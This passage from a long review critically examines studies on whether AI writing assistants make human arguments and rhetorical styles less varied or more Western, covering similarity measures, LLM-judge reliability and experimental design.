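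A variance ratio above 1, or an index above 0, means the scores have moved closer together. A plain request to improve the essay cut the standard deviation of cohesion scores from 0.47 to 0.22. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the ratio is about 4.6 and the index 0.78.

The spread of scores can narrow while essays remain organized in different ways, because a letter that opens with its claim and one that opens with a story can both be well connected and both get a 4.

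The scale also limits the spread. When the average on a scale from 1 to 5 is μ, the variance can't exceed (μ − 1)(5 − μ), which shrinks as μ approaches 5. Average cohesion rose from 2.64 to 4.09, which lowers that maximum by 27%. The actual variance fell by 78%, so the limit explains little of the drop. But in practice a judge may rarely score above 4. Essays that began with low, middling and high cohesion all came out between 4.07 and 4.12. This could happen if the essays had really become equally cohesive, or if the judge gave a 4 to any fluent student essay and a 5 only rarely.

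The replacement ratio concerns direction. It uses the distance, d, between the average positions of groups of essays:

replacement ratio = d(assisted, human) / [d(assisted, human) + d(assisted, AI-only)]

A value of 0 means the assisted essays have not moved from the unassisted ones, and a value of 1 means they coincide with essays the model wrote alone. Assisted essays can also move off the line between those two groups, so Inoshita and colleagues measured their distance from it separately.

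An invented example shows why a study of cultures needs such a measure for each country. Thesis position runs from 0 for the first sentence to 1 for the last. Without an assistant, the average position is 0.20 in Country A and 0.70 in Country B. The model on its own always puts the thesis at 0. Similarity is 1 minus the gap between two averages, so the baseline similarity between the countries is 0.50.

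| What happens with the assistant | A | B | Similarity, both assisted | Assisted B and unassisted A | Assisted A and unassisted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B moves toward A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A moves toward B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both move toward the model | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Similarity between the countries rises from 0.50 to 0.80 with every movement. The last two columns imitate the test that Agarwal and colleagues used, in which only one country has the assistant. This test distinguishes the first movement from the second. But the third movement scores even higher than the first for assisted B and unassisted A, so a researcher who looked only at that column would report Westernization when both countries were moving toward the model. The third movement's low score in the last column is a warning sign, because it shows that Country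 A has moved further from where Country B started.

The replacement ratio for Country A separates these two cases more clearly. It is 0 when only B moves and 0.75 when both move toward the model. But it is still 0.375 in the second case, when A moves away from the model, because the numerator counts movement in any direction. Researchers should therefore publish the positions as well as the ratio.

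### Whether an LLM judge is right

Several of these measures depend on a language model to label or score the texts. Kim and colleagues compared their judge with people on several tasks:

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Do two arguments substantially overlap? | 90% (κ = 0.80) | 93% (κ = 0.86) |
| Does a paragraph argue, explain, narrate or describe? | 84% (κ = 0.49) | 92% (κ = 0.71) |
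| What role or roles does a paragraph play? | 54% (κ = 0.49) | 51% (κ = 0.44) |

The statistic κ corrects for chance agreement. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). The 84% agreement in the second row is less impressive than it sounds, because the κ of 0.49 implies that chance alone would produce about 69%. Chance agreement is this high because most paragraphs in opinion essays are argumentative.

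The judge is reliable enough for measuring the unique rate but much less reliable for identifying paragraph roles, which a study of argument structure needs most. People did hardly better on roles, so the task is hard for them too. The standard was also strict, because a paragraph can have several roles and all of them had to match.

Random mistakes by the judge make groups look more alike than they are. If 80% of letters in Country A and 30% in Country B open with a claim, and the judge gets one letter in five wrong either way, the measured rates will be 68% and 38%, which shrinks the gap from 50 points to 30. Mistakes that affect one group more than another are worse, since they can create a difference or hide one.

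Some researchers check a judge by running it more than once on the same text. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 score every essay three times and found that the scores varied little, but they left the comparison with human experts to future work. Stable scores are necessary but don't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave every essay a 4 would also be stable. In the tests of QUDsim, two runs of GPT-4o overlapped by 0.78 in the answers they found, while the human annotators overlapped with each other by 0.56. This greater consistency doesn't mean that the model's answers were better than the annotators'.

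A judge may also have the bias that a study is trying to detect. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, and all of them tended to choose essays with common arguments over essays with unusual ones. Most also tended to choose an AI essay over a human essay that made the same argument. Those evaluators were choosing the better essay, not labeling paragraphs, so this doesn't prove that the labels are biased, but it is a good reason to check them.

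Inoshita and colleagues used GPT-5 to score essays that a related model, GPT-5-mini, had revised. They acknowledge that such judges tend to favor AI text and argue that comparing variances instead of averages reduces the problem. But bias can also shrink variance. If a judge gives a 4 to anything in a familiar style, for example, all the essays that adopt that style will get the same score.

AI judges trained mostly on English may misread essays from other traditions. For example, they may find no thesis in a Japanese essay that only implies one. If a writing assistant added a sentence stating that thesis, the study would report that the assistant had supplied a missing thesis, when a Japanese reader might have found it in both versions. Checking the judges against American raters might not reveal the mistake, because the raters could make it too.

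### Counting pairs instead of people

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the 24 Indian participants who wrote without an assistant form 276 pairs on each topic, or 1,104 over four topics. Across the two countries and both conditions, the main test treated 6,960 similarity scores as separate observations, although they came from 118 people. If one Indian participant wrote a very odd essay without the assistant, it would lower 29 of those scores at once, one for each unassisted American.

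This doesn't bias the average similarity, but it makes the result look far more certain than it is. A better test would shuffle which writers in each country count as assisted thousands of times, keeping each person's essays together, and recalculate the difference after each shuffle. If shuffling rarely produced a difference as large as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### What an adequate study would look like

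To test whether assistants make Japanese and American arguments more alike, researchers could ask people in both countries to write opinion letters on local questions, such as the closure of Market Street, because topics like favorite foods leave little to argue about. The Japanese participants would write on one topic in Japanese and another in English, with the topics swapped for half of them so that language and topic don't change together. Ideally, Americans who know Japanese would do the same, so that each language is a first language for some participants and a second language for others.

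The researchers would assign people at random to write without help, with a human editor, or with one of three assistants from different companies. The human editor is included because any editing may make texts more alike. If human editors also move claims to the top, the cause is an editing convention that AI has inherited. Abdulhai and colleagues made a similar comparison between AI revisions and the changes students made after expert feedback, but those students were revising their own work. Using several assistants lets the researchers distinguish one model's tendencies from those that models share. Participants also need to be free to reject suggestions, which was not possible when Inoshita and colleagues had a model rewrite finished essays.

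Raters who grew up with each tradition would then label the letters, without knowing who had used an assistant. Where Japanese and American raters disagree about whether a letter has a thesis, the researchers should report both answers, because an average would hide the difference they are studying. An LLM judge could label the rest once the researchers know its error rate for each country, language and kind of help.

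The analysis would treat each writer as one observation, so the study would need many people. Suppose that 80% of unassisted Americans and 30% of unassisted Japanese writers open with their claim, and that an assistant changes those shares to 85% and 60%, halving the gap. The researchers would need about 93 people from each country in each group, or 930 across all five groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level. The groups in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had between 24 and 36 people. Asking each person for several letters would help, but much less than recruiting more people, because someone who opens one letter with a claim will probably open the next one that way too.

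## Whether AI text follows fewer argument patterns than human text

Researchers can measure whether AI text is less varied than human text without agreeing on what counts as a culture. That makes this question easier to study than whether cultures converge, but answering one does not answer the other.

In one of the first controlled experiments, reported in 2023, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. According to Inoshita and colleagues, essays by different people were more alike when written with InstructGPT, with less variety in vocabulary and content. This fits the suspicion that tuning causes much of the loss of variety. The largest studies since then have used better models and many more essays, but did not have people write with the models.

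### Public debates answered by people and by models

Kim and colleagues compared human and AI arguments on a much larger scale in June 2026. Their human essays came from two American publications. They used 1,039 answers to 195 questions from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ended in 2018, in which several invited writers each answered the same question in about 350 words. They also used 448 responses, typically 1,150 words long, from 61 forums in *Boston Review*, which commissions replies to a lead essay. They left out questions whose answers change quickly with events, because the models were answering years after most of the people.

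Five models from different companies then answered the same questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. The researchers prompted them in three ways, which produced 23,381 essays:

- The model received only the question and answered it several times, in separate runs.
- The model wrote a whole set of essays in one run, with instructions to make them as different as possible.
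- The model received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography, and wrote an essay from that person's perspective.

When they had only the question, the models repeated one another far more than people did:

| Share of arguments that match no other in the same debate | People | Models, given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
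| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting reasons, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting reasons, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced arguments that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Another wrote that ideas of hygiene differ between societies, and another wrote that religious purification is a search for the sacred, which psychology alone can't explain.

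People also took firmer positions, with 76.1% of the human essays on yes-or-no questions strongly favoring one side, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, the summaries of all five models' main arguments begin with "While". Each contains a concession that technology experts can modernize public services, followed by a warning about democratic accountability or oversight.

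The researchers calculated the 3.4% by choosing one representative argument for each of the five models and comparing those five arguments, so it is not the share of unique arguments among all the essays the models wrote. Suppose each model makes the same common argument in 60% of its essays and a different, unshared argument in each of the rest. The common argument will represent every model, so the unique rate will be zero. But if five people each took one random essay, each from a different model, about 42% of their arguments would be unique on average. The 3.4% is good evidence that models from rival companies have nearly the same most common argument, but it overstates how often two people who asked for an essay would get that argument.

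The human figure is probably skewed too, toward more variety than is typical. Editors invited these writers, and editors planning a debate tend to choose people who disagree. Readers writing in uninvited would surely have repeated one another more often. The contributors were also used to arguing in public, unlike most people who ask a chatbot for help with a letter.

However, a study of writers whom no editor had picked for their disagreements supports the same conclusion. According to Inoshita and colleagues, Moon and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. But this comparison favors people for another reason, because applicants often write about their own lives, which gives them varied material that a model lacks.

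To check whether the models were just repeating debates they had seen in training, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six newest *Boston Review* forums, from May 2025 to February 2026. The gap remained, with 84.0% of human main arguments unique and 35.6% of the models'. This check is only partial, because all six forums appeared after Gemini's training data ended, but most appeared before the training data for GPT and Claude ended.

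### Asking the models for variety

When the researchers asked five models for essays as different as possible, the share of main arguments that were unique within a model's own set ranged from about 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. The human figure, calculated in the same way, was 62%. So current models can produce varied arguments when asked. This is useful for brainstorming, but it helps less when a thousand people each ask for one essay, because the model writes each one without seeing the others.

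A varied set of AI arguments can still miss many that people make. Each model's set matched only 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments, and all five sets together matched 73.9%. Together, they matched 98.1% of the arguments that more than one person had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models produced the argument that people should wash their hands more to save lives, but only one produced the argument about religious purification.

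Kim and colleagues call this a partial recovery of human diversity, but they don't compare it with what another group of people would have recovered. Their figures allow a rough comparison. Since 65.3% of human arguments matched none of the others in a sample of up to five, about 35% matched at least one. A typical debate had about five writers, and each model wrote as many essays as there were writers. So a model's essays covered more of the human arguments (about 50%) than the other contributors' essays did (about 35%). But the editors may have chosen contributors who wouldn't overlap, so an independent group might have covered more than 35%. Without such a group, it's unclear whether 50% is low.

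The same problem affects the arguments that only models made. Between 40% and 52% of each model's varied arguments matched no human writer's argument in that debate. For example, one model argued that extreme standards of cleanliness get in the way of human connection. None of the nine writers said this, but nine people are a small sample, and some Americans have very likely thought it.

### Reasons that fit any essay

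People who agree on a conclusion can still support it in different ways. To test this, the researchers looked for debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. Only 16 of the *New York Times* debates qualified, with 62 human essays. In those debates, asking the models for variety raised the share of their reasons that were unique from 9.1% to 22.9%, little more than half the human share. Too few *Boston Review* forums met this condition, so for those the researchers compared the largest group of people who agreed with one another to the largest group of agreeing models, even if the two groups argued different things.

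This study's third prompt is the closest to assisted writing. It gives the model a claim, a tone and some idea of who is speaking, much as a person does when they know what they want to say and ask for a draft. When five models wrote as the same person, only 6.8% of their reasons were unique. When one model wrote as several different people, the figure rose to 18.4%, still less than half the human rate. Telling a model who the writer is therefore had a limited effect. A real writer could also replace reasons they didn't like, which the study didn't test.

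The models' reasons also tended to be more general. On cybersecurity, one human writer proposed that companies use complex passwords and patch their software often, while a model wrote that security failures create costs for the public as well as for the company responsible. On disaster spending, a human writer pointed to Hurricane Sandy. The models more often cited unnamed research or recommended a broad policy. Kim and colleagues used an LLM judge to find this contrast. They did not tell the judge which reasons came from people when it compared the two groups, so labels could not have prompted it to repeat a stereotype about AI prose.

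A general reason can support either side of a debate. In 26 debates, the researchers compared essays that strongly supported a proposal with essays that strongly opposed it. AI essays on opposite sides shared 12.7% of their reasons, about twice the human rate of 6.5%. The shared reasons overlapped substantially but were rarely identical, since both rates fell below 1% under the stricter rule. For instance, essays for and against a park fee might both say that access should be fair, without explaining which policy is fairer.

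### The order of paragraphs

The models in Kim and colleagues' study were also more likely than people to open with the thesis and end with a proposal. After a paragraph of support, people moved to a proposal 12.3% of the time in the *New York Times* debates and models 29.4%. In *Boston Review*, the figures were 7.2% and 17.7%. People more often added another paragraph of support.

The researchers describe this as a more fixed structure, but the transitions don't quite show that:

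| What follows a support paragraph, *New York Times* | People | Models, given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% |
| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% |
| Anything else | 37.2% | 34.6% |

The best guess for the next paragraph's role is always "more support", and that guess is right more often for the human essays than for the AI ones. On this measure, the models order their paragraphs differently but not more predictably. Their openings and endings seem more regular. But this evidence depends on the labels for paragraph roles, which are the least reliable in the study.

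Paragraph types (argument, explanation, narration or description) give better evidence of narrowing, because both people and the judge labeled them more consistently. In the *New York Times* essays, 71.5% of human paragraphs argued a point. In the models' essays, the share was about 89% or 90% even when the researchers asked for as much variety as possible in "argumentative flow" or supplied a writer's perspective. These models rarely wrote pieces that were mostly narration, like the bread-shop letter about Market Street.

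### Higher scores for common arguments

The six automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested tended to favor essays that made a common argument over essays that made a unique one. Across 102 debates, they favored the common argument 59% to 75% of the time among human essays and 62% to 72% of the time among AI essays, depending on the evaluator. Only one of these twelve results was weak enough to be chance. Two of the evaluators are reward models, which developers use to tune models. If readers value unusual arguments, developers could in principle tune models to produce more of them, but tuning with these evaluators would favor common arguments instead.

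The researchers also compared 550 pairs of essays in which a person and a model made equivalent main arguments. Both reward models favored the AI essay in every debate. Three other evaluators did so in at least 89% of debates, and only a model trained to score creative writing was about evenly divided. Tuning models with evaluators like these would reward both the most common argument and the models' usual way of developing it, which could plausibly sustain the pattern.

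The evaluators may favor common arguments partly because those arguments are good. A judge that rated the essays on 15 aspects of argument quality also favored the common arguments, in 62% of debates for human essays and 64% for AI essays. Kim and colleagues did not measure quality and warn against assuming that a distinctive argument is a better one. Argument quality is harder to use as an explanation for the preference for AI essays when both essays make the same argument, though the AI essays may have been clearer or better organized. The study shows what these evaluators reward, but it does not show that any company's tuning has made its models' arguments more alike.

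### Student essays revised by a model

In March 2026, Inoshita and colleagues studied revision instead of drafting. They used 1,375 essays from a public collection in which students wrote about car-free cities or the US Electoral College, with standard instructions and source materials. These students make a fairer baseline than invited contributors because no editor chose them for their differences. GPT-5-mini revised each essay under three instructions and also wrote 1,375 essays of its own from the assignments.

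The average quality score from GPT-5 rose from 2.69 to between 4.23 and 4.74 on a six-point scale. The spread of the other scores changed in different directions:

| Change in variance after revision | "Please improve" | Stronger structure and counterarguments | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (how well the parts connect) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Structural originality (departure from standard templates) | −36% | −29% | −52% |
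| Argument depth (layers of reasoning between claim and evidence) | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Perspectives (how many viewpoints, and how well they are combined) | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract claims and concrete examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Differences in cohesion shrank the most, whatever the instruction. This is probably the least worrying change in the table, because it came largely from weak essays catching up with strong ones, and few teachers would want to keep differences that arise because some students don't connect their paragraphs.

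The loss of structural originality matters more for this subject. The 34 most original essays fell from an average of 2.86 to 2.05 after revision, while the 505 least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Some of this drop is expected, because a few of the highest-scoring essays will have scored high by luck. But the overall variance also fell, even though the average had moved away from the bottom of the scale, which normally gives scores more room to spread.

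The increase for perspectives may not mean that students' viewpoints became more varied, because the score reflects how many viewpoints an essay contains and how well it combines them, not which ones it contains. If the model added the same objection about late buses to half the essays on car-free cities, those essays would score higher than the rest, and the spread of scores could grow even though the objections had become more alike. The instruction to add counterarguments raised the average score from 1.62 to 3.43, so the model must have supplied many viewpoints that the students had not. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that it supplied similar ones to many students.

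Part of the increase in variance may also come from the scale. The students' scores were bunched near 1, the lowest possible score. The plain request and the rewrite request raised the averages enough to increase the largest possible variance by about 40% and 50%, respectively, while the actual variance grew by 30% and 46%. With the third instruction, the actual variance grew by 4%, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

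Inoshita and colleagues consider their finding on argument depth the most novel. When the same model revised the same essays, two instructions narrowed the range of depth and the third nearly doubled its variance. They conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not built into it. They argue that a vague request leaves the structure to the model, while a specific one makes the model respond to what each student wrote.

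The wider spread in the essays revised for structure could instead come mostly from the model's own variation, not from differences between students. These essays had an average depth of 3.36 and a standard deviation of 0.37, almost identical to the 3.37 and 0.35 for essays the model wrote alone. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the students who reasoned most deeply before the revision still did so afterwards. If they did not, the instruction produced variety without preserving the students' individual ways of arguing.

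Across all five features, the revised essays ended up much closer to the essays the model wrote alone than to the students' originals. On average, they were between two and just over three times as far from the originals. They did not fall exactly on the line between the two groups, so the students' drafts, the instructions or both still had some influence.

The main results held for both topics, with one exception. Movement between abstract claims and concrete examples became more varied in the explanatory essays about car-free cities, but slightly less varied in the argumentative essays about the Electoral College. The increase in the table is therefore weak evidence about arguments.

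The biggest weakness is that no student took part in the revision. A student might have rejected many of the changes, or kept asking for improvements until even less of the draft remained. The models that wrote and scored the text all came from one company, so the pattern that all the essays moved toward could be specific to that company's models. Kim and colleagues used five models, which makes this less likely for the choice of arguments, but nobody has repeated the test for cohesion or depth with other models.

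### How ChatGPT and British students address the reader

Neither study measured metadiscourse, which linguists have traditionally used to compare writing across cultures. Feng Jiang and Ken Hyland measured it in a series of papers comparing 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 by ChatGPT. The topics included fox hunting, boxing, the lottery and Britain's relationship with the EU. In *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024), they counted the ways a text involves its reader, and in *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026), the ways it expresses the writer's certainty, attitude and presence.

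| Markers per 1,000 words | ChatGPT | British students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("perhaps", "would") | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters ("certainly", "surely") | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers ("unfortunately") | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mention ("I", "me") | 0.08 | 3.20 |
| Directives ("we need to", "consider") | 1.84 | 6.12 |
| Appeals to shared knowledge ("traditionally") | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| Questions | 0.08 | 1.72 |
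| Personal asides | 0.00 | 1.17 |

Overall, the students used about three times as many markers of both kinds per 1,000 words as ChatGPT, with 16.99 against 5.40 for involving the reader and 37.55 against 12.26 for stance. They asked 134 questions, while ChatGPT asked six. One student, discussing a scientist who works on genes, asked "But are we right to blame him?" and then invited the reader to imagine that he had found a cure for cancer. Another interrupted a sentence about the Channel Tunnel to add "hopefully in the near future", while ChatGPT produced no asides of this kind.

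Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, found that ChatGPT's essays favored transitions and references to other parts of the text. These include additions such as "moreover" and announcements such as "this essay will", according to *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy*, Hyland's review of the series. In Hinds's terms, ChatGPT's prose was thoroughly writer-responsible, since it told readers how the parts fit together. But it gave little sense of a particular person talking to another.

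These contrasts are large, but some depend on how the linguists counted. They counted "would" as a hedge, and it makes up 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges but only 18 of ChatGPT's 543. The word often just describes an imagined future, such as what would happen if boxing became illegal. Without it, the students hedged about 1.9 times as often as ChatGPT instead of 2.8 times. The student total for involving the reader is also uncertain, because the paper gives two counts for the students' use of words such as "we" and "you", 499 and 799. The higher count would make the contrast with ChatGPT larger.

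The prompt may explain some of the impersonal tone. Published accounts differ on whether the researchers told ChatGPT it was "competent in academic writing", "an expert in academic writing", or a competent student. An expert role would encourage a more formal style than the students used. The quoted prompt asks for 16 essays at once, although *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* describes each essay as generated independently. The model was GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Every paper in the series analyzes the same 290 essays, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

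Most of these figures are averages, so they show that ChatGPT's style was different, not that it was more uniform. Jiang and Hyland do claim that it was more uniform, because the standard deviation for reader involvement was smaller among the ChatGPT essays (0.31) than among the students' (0.89). But ChatGPT used fewer markers, and rarer features have less room to vary. The standard deviation was about 6% of the average for ChatGPT and 5% for the students. Their measure of how evenly the markers are distributed does suggest that ChatGPT was more uniform. However, they report a value for ChatGPT's personal asides even though there were none, so it is hard to know how reliable the measure is.

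The near absence of certain devices is more convincing. ChatGPT's 145 essays contained only six questions, so nearly all of them lacked a device that many students used. The students also softened claims with a wider set of phrases, such as "in my opinion", "on the whole" and "probably", while ChatGPT relied heavily on "often", "could" and "may". But ChatGPT's overall vocabulary was not narrower. Its essays contained 7,164 different words and the students' essays 6,975, even though the students wrote about 5,000 more words in total.

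### Narrower, or only different

Kim and colleagues describe the models' reasons as more hedged than people's, while Jiang and Hyland found that students hedged far more than ChatGPT. The two studies used different models and different kinds of writers, but they also mean different things by hedging. Kim and colleagues mean balancing several interests without committing to an action, and Jiang and Hyland mean using words such as "perhaps". The models' argument about Silicon Valley is hedged only in the first sense, because it grants something to each side in flat, confident sentences. A student who writes "I think boxing should perhaps be banned" hedges only in the second sense. An LLM judge that scored both texts for "hedging" could easily miss this difference.

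The evidence that AI text varies less than human text is strongest for the main argument a model gives by default and the reasons it offers in support. It is also strong for cohesion in revised essays, and somewhat weaker for departures from standard templates. Vocabulary was not less varied in the essays Jiang and Hyland studied, and main arguments need not be less varied when someone asks the model for a varied set. The results for depth and perspectives depend too much on the instruction and the scoring to show whether AI text varies less. For paragraph order and ways of addressing the reader, the studies mostly show that AI text differs from human text on average, rather than that it varies less. People's writing would still change if they adopted these AI patterns.

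None of the studies compares cultures. Kim and colleagues did not group their writers by background, and Inoshita and colleagues did not separate students by nationality or first language. Jiang and Hyland studied only one national group, British students, but ChatGPT wrote very differently from them. This bears on the idea that models simply write like Westerners. An assistant that wrote like the ChatGPT in their study would remove rhetorical questions from both British writing and Turkish writing like that of Uysal's participants, whereas one with Western habits might be expected to remove them only from the Turkish writing.

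## Whether writers from different countries converge when they use an assistant

An assistant can make people in different countries write more alike only if they keep its suggestions. They might instead ignore the ones that don't suit them, or edit them to fit their own habits. Testing this requires an experiment in which people from more than one country write with an assistant and without one. Researchers who worry about Westernization most often cite the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which compared Indians and Americans.

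### Four short tasks in India and the United States

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a paid research platform, and randomly assigned them to write alone or with inline suggestions from GPT-4o. Thirty-six Indians and 29 Americans received suggestions, while 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote alone. Everyone wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favorite food, a favorite celebrity or public figure, and a favorite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

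The average cosine similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it. The table shows this and the other comparisons as effect sizes, meaning the rise in average similarity divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Whose texts the researchers compared | Effect of the assistant on similarity |
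|---|---|
| Indians with other Indians | 0.26 |
| Americans with other Americans | 0.33 |
| Indians with Americans, both assisted | 0.44 |
| Assisted Indians with unassisted Americans | 0.22 |
| Assisted Americans with unassisted Indians | 0.12 |

Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the convergence between the countries is a general rise in similarity. The effects within the countries were about two-thirds as large as the effect between them. If the similarity scores were about equally spread out in each comparison, only about a third of the rise between the countries, or roughly 0.02 on the similarity scale, came from Indians and Americans becoming less distinct.

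A classifier that guessed each writer's country was right for 90.6% of the texts written without the assistant and 83.5% of those written with it. If the figures hold up, the assisted texts contain less information about the writer's country, but still enough for the classifier to identify it in most cases.

The figures are less certain than they look. The main test treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although 118 people wrote all the texts. The researchers also trained 20 classifiers for each condition and compared the two sets of accuracy scores, but the classifiers in each set learned from nearly the same texts, so their scores were not independent either. The p-value for the drop in accuracy was 0.03, and a stricter test might well have put it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

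### Which way the writing moved

The last two rows of the table are the evidence for Westernization. Indians who used the assistant wrote more like unassisted Americans (0.22), and Americans who used it wrote more like unassisted Indians, but the shift was smaller (0.12). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the assistant may be driving Indian writing toward Western styles more than the reverse. They did not report a test of whether 0.22 and 0.12 differ reliably, and with so few people in each group, a handful of unusual writers could have produced the gap.

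The same table contains some evidence for the rival view that models have a pattern of their own. If the assistant had shifted the two countries' texts in unrelated directions, the effects when only one country has it should add up to about the effect when both do. They add up to 0.34, but the effect when both had it was 0.44. When similarity is an average of cosines, a surplus like this means that both countries' texts moved partly in the same direction, as they would if one model were pulling both toward its own style. The calculation is rough because the spread of scores differs a little between comparisons, and the surplus is small enough to be chance.

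With the assistant, texts became more alike within both countries. The increase was slightly larger among Americans than among Indians, but the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that assistants mainly press Western norms on everyone else, which would have made Indian texts more uniform and left American ones almost unchanged. Without the assistant, Indians' texts were already a little more alike than Americans', so Indian writing was not unusually varied to begin with.

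The measure that best fits Westernization is vocabulary variety, the share of distinct words in a text. Indians used a less varied vocabulary than Americans without the assistant but caught up when they used it, while the Americans' variety stayed the same. The Westernization view predicts this one-sided change, but it would also happen if GPT-4o's vocabulary were about as varied as an American's. Two texts can also have equally varied vocabularies without sharing many words. The researchers did not collect texts that GPT-4o wrote alone, which would have shown how close each country's writing came to the model's.

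### How much of the text the assistant wrote

On average, the assistant wrote 53% of the characters in texts by Indians who used it, compared with 42% for Americans. Accepting more text from the same model should change a person's writing more, even if nothing in the suggestions is especially Western.

If the shift grows in proportion to the share of AI text, Indians' heavier use of the assistant could explain up to half of the gap. Had they used it only as much as Americans did, their effect would have been about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.42 / 0.53) instead of 0.22, which is still above the Americans' 0.12. The rest of the gap might reflect a Western slant in the suggestions, or chance.

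Agarwal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that greater trust in AI and greater reliance on it are themselves cultural characteristics, and that researchers who remove them from the analysis may overlook the harm they do. This reply is good for predicting what will happen when the same tool reaches both countries, but weaker for determining whether a Western model caused the shift. The researchers also suggest that people who write English as a second language may find suggestions more useful. If so, a culturally neutral assistant would produce the same asymmetry, including between native and non-native speakers within one country.

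Reliance also depends on the setting. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave similar tasks and suggestions to 73 Indians and 76 Americans. Among those who saw only the ordinary editor, Indians took 51% of their text from the assistant, about as much as before, but Americans took only 22%. To discourage people from relying on the AI, the recruitment notice had described the study as collecting personal stories from around the world, and this may have affected Americans more. All the participants had the assistant, so the study can't show whether it made writing from the two countries more alike.

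The amount of text people take from an assistant is not the only thing that affects how alike their writing is. In a study by Gao and colleagues, some participants first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about matters such as religion and family. They took 24% of their text from the assistant, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart, and their texts were less alike (a similarity of 0.46 against 0.53). Two other groups answered the questions themselves before seeing the chart. Indians and Americans in those groups also relied on the assistant somewhat less, yet their texts were more alike, at 0.58 and 0.60. Gao and colleagues tested only for a fall in similarity, so they could not have detected this rise.

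Agarwal and colleagues report that Indians changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%. This would support the argument that Western users can accept suggestions as they are while others have to fix them. To test the difference, they drew 100 random resamples of the tasks from each country and treated each resample as a new observation. This makes the result look too certain, and drawing 1,000 resamples would have made it look even more certain without adding any participants. The percentages typically varied by more than four points between resamples, about as much as the difference between the countries, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

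### Subject, style and stock phrases

Three of the four tasks invite people to name things from their own country, so a fall in similarity scores or classifier accuracy might only reflect a change of subject. The assistant's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. No unassisted Indian chose sushi as a favorite food, but three assisted texts mentioned it. Indian public figures fell from 54% of choices without the assistant to 44% with it. Christmas, always the first festival suggested, rose only slightly, from three of 24 writers to five of 36. These numbers are too small to show a change in what Indians prefer to write about.

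Descriptions of Indian subjects were also less detailed when writers used the assistant. One unassisted writer described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps, while an assisted text on the same festival mentioned family gatherings, gifts, "happiness and warmth". Another unassisted writer explained how to cook biryani in the Malabar style and what to serve with it. An assisted writer praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers see a Western gaze in these phrases, and they may be right about words like "rich" and "aromatic". But they examined only Indian texts in this way. Kim and colleagues found that models give general reasons on American topics too, so an assisted American might have described Thanksgiving just as blandly.

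The emails are better evidence of a change in style because their subject is more neutral. The classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% on unassisted emails to 60% on the 65 assisted ones. That is about 39 correct guesses, only three more than it would have got by always answering "Indian". The assistant had removed nearly all the differences the classifier could detect between the two countries' emails.

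The assistant probably erased these differences with rather ordinary phrases. The most common suggestions for this task included "finds you well" and "request a two-week". How a person greets a boss and words a request is part of rhetorical style, and respect for rank tends to show there. But people everywhere also rely on formulas for these parts of an email. If an American formula replaced an Indian one, a cultural marker disappeared, but that is a smaller change than reasoning differently with a superior.

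The researchers' grammar check makes corrected errors an unlikely cause, but it left out spelling because the program marked Indian names as mistakes. Corrected spelling could therefore have contributed slightly.

None of the tasks required writers to defend a position against people who might disagree. Nearly everyone, in any country, would answer "What is your favorite food and why?" by naming the food and then explaining the choice, so the experiment left almost no room for a writer to lead up to the main claim or for an assistant to move it. An essay question like the one on money and happiness that Abdulhai and colleagues used would have let writers choose where to put the main claim. The convergence that Agarwal and colleagues found is in subject, detail, vocabulary and phrasing.

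### Japanese and American emails in the writers' own languages

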